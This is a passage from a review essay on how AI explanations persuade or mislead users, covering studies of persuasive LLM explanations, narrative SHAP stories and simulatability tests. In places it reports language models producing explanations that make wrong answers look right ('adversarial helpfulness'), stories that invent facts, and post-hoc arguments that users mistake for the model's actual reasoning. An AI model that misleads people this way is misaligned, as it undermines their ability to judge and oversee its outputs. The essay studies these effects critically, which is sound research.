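| Explanation using race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can match a model's decisions closely while citing different facts from the ones the model uses, because many facts about people are correlated. If everyone over 65 draws a pension and nobody else does, the rule "we refuse pensioners" matches every decision of a bank that refuses people over 65. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way.

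Fidelity scores therefore barely reveal the problem. The explanation that persuaded 88% of students was only 0.7 percentage points less faithful than the one that persuaded 10%. It only just meets Herman's definition of a persuasive explanation. If the researchers had defined its form as "rules that do not mention race or gender", it might have counted as descriptive.

Students also clearly needed more than a general warning to understand the explanations' limits. Every student had read beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The warning was true and relevant, but most of those who saw the two explanations without race and gender trusted the model anyway. The study had no group without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped at all.

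With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The earlier questions may have widened the gap by prompting students to look for race and gender, and the decision was hypothetical. Still, this is fairly direct evidence of harm, because nearly all the students who saw the model itself rejected it, and the others would presumably have done the same if they had known how it worked.

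In a follow-up, six other students could explore the model's behaviour, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people can't establish much, but the result fits Gilpin and colleagues' recommendation that users should be able to get more detail.

### Does more persuasive wording change decisions?

The law students said what they would do with a model, but they didn't use it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make decisions with an AI's help and varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Half judged whether a student would pass or fail a course, and the other half judged from census records whether a person earned more than a certain amount.

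The language model GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and explained it in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. A fourth group saw only the prediction. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o had made the same prediction in all three styles, so only the explanations differed between groups. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes. After some practice, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

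The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. They expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. They also expected people's confidence to become a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no sign that the explanations affected how well confidence matched accuracy. Reliance, or how often people followed the AI, did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. Only neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase over no explanation. Persuasive explanations produced a similar but weaker increase, and the effect tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

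Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions, an analysis they had not planned. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could tell to some extent when to trust it. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones.

This helps explain how reliance could rise while accuracy stayed the same. With only two possible answers, a person decides correctly by following a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one:

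$$\text{accuracy} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Here *a* is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, *R* is how often the person follows right predictions, and *W* is how often the person follows wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. If an explanation raises *R* by 3 percentage points and *W* by 7, the person's accuracy doesn't change, because the extra mistakes cancel the extra successes. If it raises both by 5 points, the person's accuracy should rise by 2 points, because most of the predictions are right.

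The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point rise in accuracy. Even if people differed only by luck, the gap in accuracy between two groups of 80 people making 20 decisions each would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on accuracy in either direction, but it can't rule out a small one.

There were other hints that persuasive wording does harm. People took much longer to respond after reading an extremely persuasive explanation. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% for persuasive explanations and 23.8% for extremely persuasive ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness was not the only way they differed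 from the others.

The experiment doesn't support a simple rule against persuasive wording. The explanations most clearly linked to extra reliance were the neutral ones, which weren't written to persuade. If the harm is that people follow wrong advice more often, a plain, well-meant explanation can cause it too. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which gave them a chance to correct their trust that most users of such systems don't get.

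### Stories that convince and inform

An explanation can also persuade people and inform them at the same time. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP values into short stories about why a model had made its prediction. One story about a refused loan mentioned the applicant's overdrawn account and lack of a job. In a survey, 66 people without a background in data science found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases.

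The researchers also checked what people understood. They showed 68 people a story for some loan applicants and a chart of SHAP values for others, and asked the same four questions about each format. For the last question, the figures measure how often people made the same decision as the model.

| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
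| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you approve this applicant? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The largest one is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, and people had to pick a summary in the first question. The second question is a better test, since people had to work out how the model would respond to a change. The 16-point improvement there is worthwhile, although the stories and charts were about different applicants.

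These stories are probably persuasive explanations by Herman's definition, because they leave out the less important features to be easier to read. Still, they seem to have given people a better idea of how the model worked than the fuller charts did. People would not have had this benefit under a rule against every sacrifice of faithfulness. The stories also didn't push people towards the model's decisions, since people matched those decisions equally often with either format.

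However, the stories weren't always true. One example that Martens and colleagues print describes the loan applicant as living in his own house, although the data above it lists him as renting. Five of the data scientists they surveyed complained that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

Another part of the study suggests that people's approval depends little on such things. Participants looked at pictures that an image classifier had got wrong, such as a lighthouse it had labelled a missile, and wrote their own explanation of the mistake. Then they compared it with one from GPT-4. In one version, GPT-4 was given the part of the picture that changed the classifier's answer when blurred, which for the lighthouse was a cloud. Participants found these explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time.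 In the other version, GPT-4 had to guess without this information, and participants still found its explanations at least as convincing as their own 66.8% of the time.

One data scientist thought the stories could help business users "trust the model's output more easily" and help a company write a rejection to a customer. The same story, written to teach people about a model, would then be used to reassure them. The claim by Gilpin and colleagues implies that this change of purpose could make the story unethical if customers had no way to know that it might be partly invented.

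### When the answer is wrong

Persuasion matters most when the system has made a mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues review several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. In one of these studies, Ajwani and colleagues call this effect "adversarial helpfulness", meaning that an explanation helps a wrong answer look right.

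People are open to such influence even on questions they should be able to judge for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. On average, ratings rose when people saw a language model's argument for an answer and fell when they saw its argument against one.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people on questions they mostly couldn't answer. High school graduates judged whether a language model had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column gives the share of responses in which people found that the explanation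 helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

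The paper's abstract calls the one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative, yet they slightly raised the overall accuracy of people's judgements, from 53.8% to 58.3%. Acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6 points and acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8. With about 100 judgements behind each percentage, differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, including the small increase in wrong answers accepted and the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

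The helpfulness ratings are more troubling. People most often credited the one-sided arguments with showing them how the AI had reached its answer, but a different language model had written those arguments afterwards. They least often credited the text that the first model had produced before answering. Researchers dispute how faithfully such text reflects a model's reasoning, but it at least came from the model that gave the answer.

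Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also propose treating explanations whose faithfulness is in doubt as arguments for a person to weigh, not as accounts of how the model decided. In medicine, a language model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This proposal is in some tension with their first claim, but it suggests another answer to Herman's first question, which is that a persuasive explanation becomes deceptive when someone offers it as a description of the model. A barrister's closing speech deceives no one by leaving out how she privately reached her view of the case, because nobody expects it to describe that.

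Under that proposal, the format with arguments on both sides seems like the natural choice, and people accepted wrong answers least often with it in the exam experiment. But they found it helpful only 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided format, so a developer who chose between the two by asking users would probably keep the one-sided arguments.

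## What can human evaluation show about an explanation?

Asking users whether an explanation was helpful measures their opinion of it. Researchers can also ask people to predict what the model will do or to find a fault in the model. An explanation that scores well on one of these tests may score badly on another.

In the loan example, the officer would like the rule "high income and home owner" best, but the rule "high income and low debt" would help her predict more of the model's decisions. Suppose the model also refuses the few applicants who are over 80. Neither rule mentions age, so neither would help her discover this fault. Because these applicants are rare, she could miss the fault and still predict the model's decisions almost as well.

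The early warnings apply most directly to people's opinions of explanations, since explanations that placate people, comfort them or match their expectations would tend to get good ratings. The warnings apply less to prediction tasks, because a mistaken belief about the model lowers people's scores. Some people still predict well for the wrong reasons, as with the social media feeds.

Fault-finding tests are the least likely to reward persuasion over accuracy, because a reassuring explanation makes people more likely to miss the fault, which lowers the score. The husky experiment was a test of this kind. However, these tests require a model with a fault that researchers already know about. People who can predict a model's output may also still miss its faults. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a simple model's workings predicted its output better but did less to correct its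 worst error.

### Gilpin and colleagues' four kinds of evaluation

Gilpin and colleagues wrote that most of the research they surveyed evaluated explanations in one of four ways:

1. Completeness compared with the original model. For an explanation model, this means fidelity.
2. Completeness on a substitute task. A saliency map doesn't predict the model's decisions, but researchers can cover each part of a picture in turn, record how much the output changes, and compare the results with the map.
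3. Detecting biased models. Researchers build some models that rely on a particular pattern and some that don't, then check whether the explanations reveal the difference.
4. Human evaluation. People judge how reasonable an explanation is, meaning how well it matches their expectations, or use it to predict the model's behaviour or find its biases.

The fourth kind covers opinions, predictions and fault-finding, so a recommendation to use "human evaluation" leaves open which of them a researcher should measure.

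Gilpin and colleagues suggested the first two kinds for methods that explain how a network processes an input, such as LIME. For systems designed to produce their own explanations, they suggested human evaluation and bias detection. Some of these systems learn from people's explanations to write a "because" sentence, much like the Frogger system. The risk of persuasion is greatest here, because if people rate how well the sentences match their expectations, they reward much the same quality that training did, and neither the training nor the rating checks whether a sentence gives the real reason for the decision.

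One of the survey's examples is a system that answers questions about pictures, explains each answer in writing and marks the relevant part of the picture. Both kinds of explanation scored well for user trust and quality. But the system had already made its decision and generated the explanations from it. They could still have reported its earlier reasons accurately, but high trust scores can't show that they did.

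Gilpin and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their survey. An explanation may seem unreasonable because of a fault in either the system or its explanation generator. A system may also have used unreasonable rules even when its explanation seems reasonable, and an evaluation of reasonableness alone can miss this. To help address this problem, they referred readers to Doshi-Velez and Kim's user studies, which include prediction tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg later advised against using opinions to test faithfulness at all.

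### Predicting answers about pictures

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 Mechanical Turk workers to predict the behavior of a model that answered questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 practice pictures and 50 test pictures. During practice, some workers received feedback after every guess.

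The model's answers followed patterns that people could learn. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and when asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour in the scene, even if the object wasn't in the picture.

| Method of predicting | Whether the model is correct | The model's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same prediction for a question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
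| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Workers also tried three kinds of explanation: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them), a map of the words and picture regions it weighted most, and a GradCAM heatmap. None made a statistically significant difference on either task, with or without feedback. One worker commented that the model looking at the right spot "doesn't always mean she will guess correctly".

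The heatmaps may have contained information that people couldn't use. A small neural network predicted the model's failures 73.1% of the time when given the question and the heatmap, compared with 65% when given the question and a description of the picture. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations, but the same design easily detected the benefit of feedback. People may learn how a model behaves better from fifty examples of its answers than from an explanation of each answer.

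### A stricter prediction test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised several earlier prediction tests, including the one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for showing people explanations of the model's output on the same inputs for which they had to predict it. An explanation can then reveal the answer, as LIME does when it displays the predicted probability. This flaw would make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't explain why Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit.

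For their own tests, Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Half of the models' classifications in the forward test were wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

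In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

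The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The left two columns group the results by data, and the right two group the same results by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for a few words or facts | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that usually gives the same output | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
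| Prototype: a similar known case | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary: steps that flip the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite: all four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, luck alone would produce about one such result on average. The margins of error are wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points, so several of the other methods may also have helped. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every student had more of it before making the second set of predictions, and no group repeated the task without explanations.

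The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did", a more demanding question than whether they liked it. The composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve accuracy on either kind of data. For income records, their average rating was 5.1, but they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly after seeing it. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for income records was nearly the same. They noted that this doesn't prove there is no link. At the top of the range, accuracy would be roughly 20 points higher for a rating of 6 than for a rating of 2, which would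 make ratings quite informative.

An explanation can seem relevant and still be useless for prediction. In one case, the model had classified a review as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and students had no basis for their prediction.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reached a firmer conclusion about language models that explain their own answers. People read a model's explanation and guessed how the model would answer related questions. The accuracy of their guesses did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. The paper therefore warned that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations more useful for predicting its answers.

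Confidence can also rise much more than accuracy. Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each percentage is based on 700 predictions, so the increase in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

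Explanations didn't improve people's accuracy on two of the seven types of question, although Hong and Roth wrote that they "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

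### When a language model does the predicting

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers now often have a language model make the predictions instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this method to compare two sources of explanation. One was feature attribution, which alters parts of a text to find which ones most affect a model's answer. The other was the model's own explanation, written either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a short justification after it.

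Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, then predicted how each model would answer a different question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table gives the percentage-point increase in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
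|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent versions are a useful comparison because another language model wrote them from the attribution results, with instructions to add nothing. They barely helped, while a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence helped a great deal. People might well have rated the fluent versions higher, but nobody collected ratings.

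The poor results for justifications written afterwards fit Lipton's suspicion of post-hoc explanations. But in Hong and Roth's January experiment, language models gained about as much from such justifications as from step-by-step reasoning, so the difference may depend on the task.

Step-by-step reasoning may also help by providing information about the passage, which would make it easier to predict any model given the same passage. When GPT-5-mini was given Llama's reasoning, its predictions of Llama improved by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other two models improved by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than from explaining the model.

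It is also unclear whether these results would hold for people, as Hong and Roth acknowledged. In January, their language model had matched the human participants' answers only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would match half the time.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that language models can make good predictions without using the explanations much. They had several language models predict how other models would classify texts. The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong classifications, so always predicting the correct label would have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They seem to have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers even without explanations, and adding explanations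 changed their predictions only slightly.

In one comparison, the model had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used words such as "professor" and "faculty", which counted as evidence against "dentist". Both sets of explanations led to an average score of 71.2%.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forces the predictor to learn from the examples or explanations. But with these labels, Poché and colleagues got the best scores from a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class. It revealed that "Class_1" meant "surgeon", for example, but not how the model recognised surgeons. The June comparison subtracts the score without an explanation, which removes whatever the predictor could do alone. However, an explanation could still raise the score by helping the predictor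 answer the question itself.

Replacing human judges with AI judges doesn't remove the problem of persuasion. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations generally made AI judges accept more wrong answers about pictures.

### The case for fitting explanations to users

An explanation can be faithful but useless to the person who receives it. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, using the example of software that detects fake product reviews. A common method highlights the words that most influenced the software. Because real and fake reviews use similar vocabulary, these words can look arbitrary to a shopper. The researchers argue that focusing only on faithfulness can be dangerous, because it may give people a false sense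 of understanding without helping them make sense of the decision.

The researchers began by interviewing ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions and sales talk. The researchers then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its decisions in terms of these cues. In one example, ChatGPT pointed out that a reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

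In an online study, 166 people compared these written explanations to highlighted words for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better), the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. One participant called the highlighting "quite difficult to follow".

Participants clearly preferred the written explanations, but the study measured only their opinions, not whether the explanations were faithful or helped anyone identify fake reviews. Also, the highlighted words came from a different classifier, so participants weren't comparing two explanations of the same model.

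The questionnaire ratings can't be used to separate the opinions from one another, because satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, and trust and help with decisions 0.96. One statement about understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. But the researchers had designed ChatGPT's instructions to reflect people's reasoning, not the classifier's internal logic, and had asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". High ratings on this statement may therefore show that people believed they could see how the AI worked, but nobody had checked whether they could.

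The study also gives only weak support for the claim about false understanding, because participants who found the highlighting confusing knew they hadn't understood it. The experiment by Baer and colleagues is closer to what Naveed and colleagues fear, since some people in it felt they understood the AI, but the misplaced heatmaps they saw were inaccurate.

Still, the written explanations have an advantage over highlighted words because they give a shopper a claim she can check. She can reread the review and see that the two stories about the toy conflict. That contradiction is a reason to distrust the review even if it did not affect ChatGPT's decision.

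Naveed and colleagues accept that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation is also dangerous, and propose judging explanations on two scales. "Model-fit" is whether an explanation lets people understand and check how the system decided, and "world-fit" is whether it connects the decision to evidence they can assess. A researcher could test model-fit for the toy review by removing the contradiction and checking whether ChatGPT still called the review fake. To test world-fit, the researcher could measure whether the explanation made shoppers better at telling real reviews from fake ones, including reviews that ChatGPT had misclassified. The study could not test this last case because ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly.
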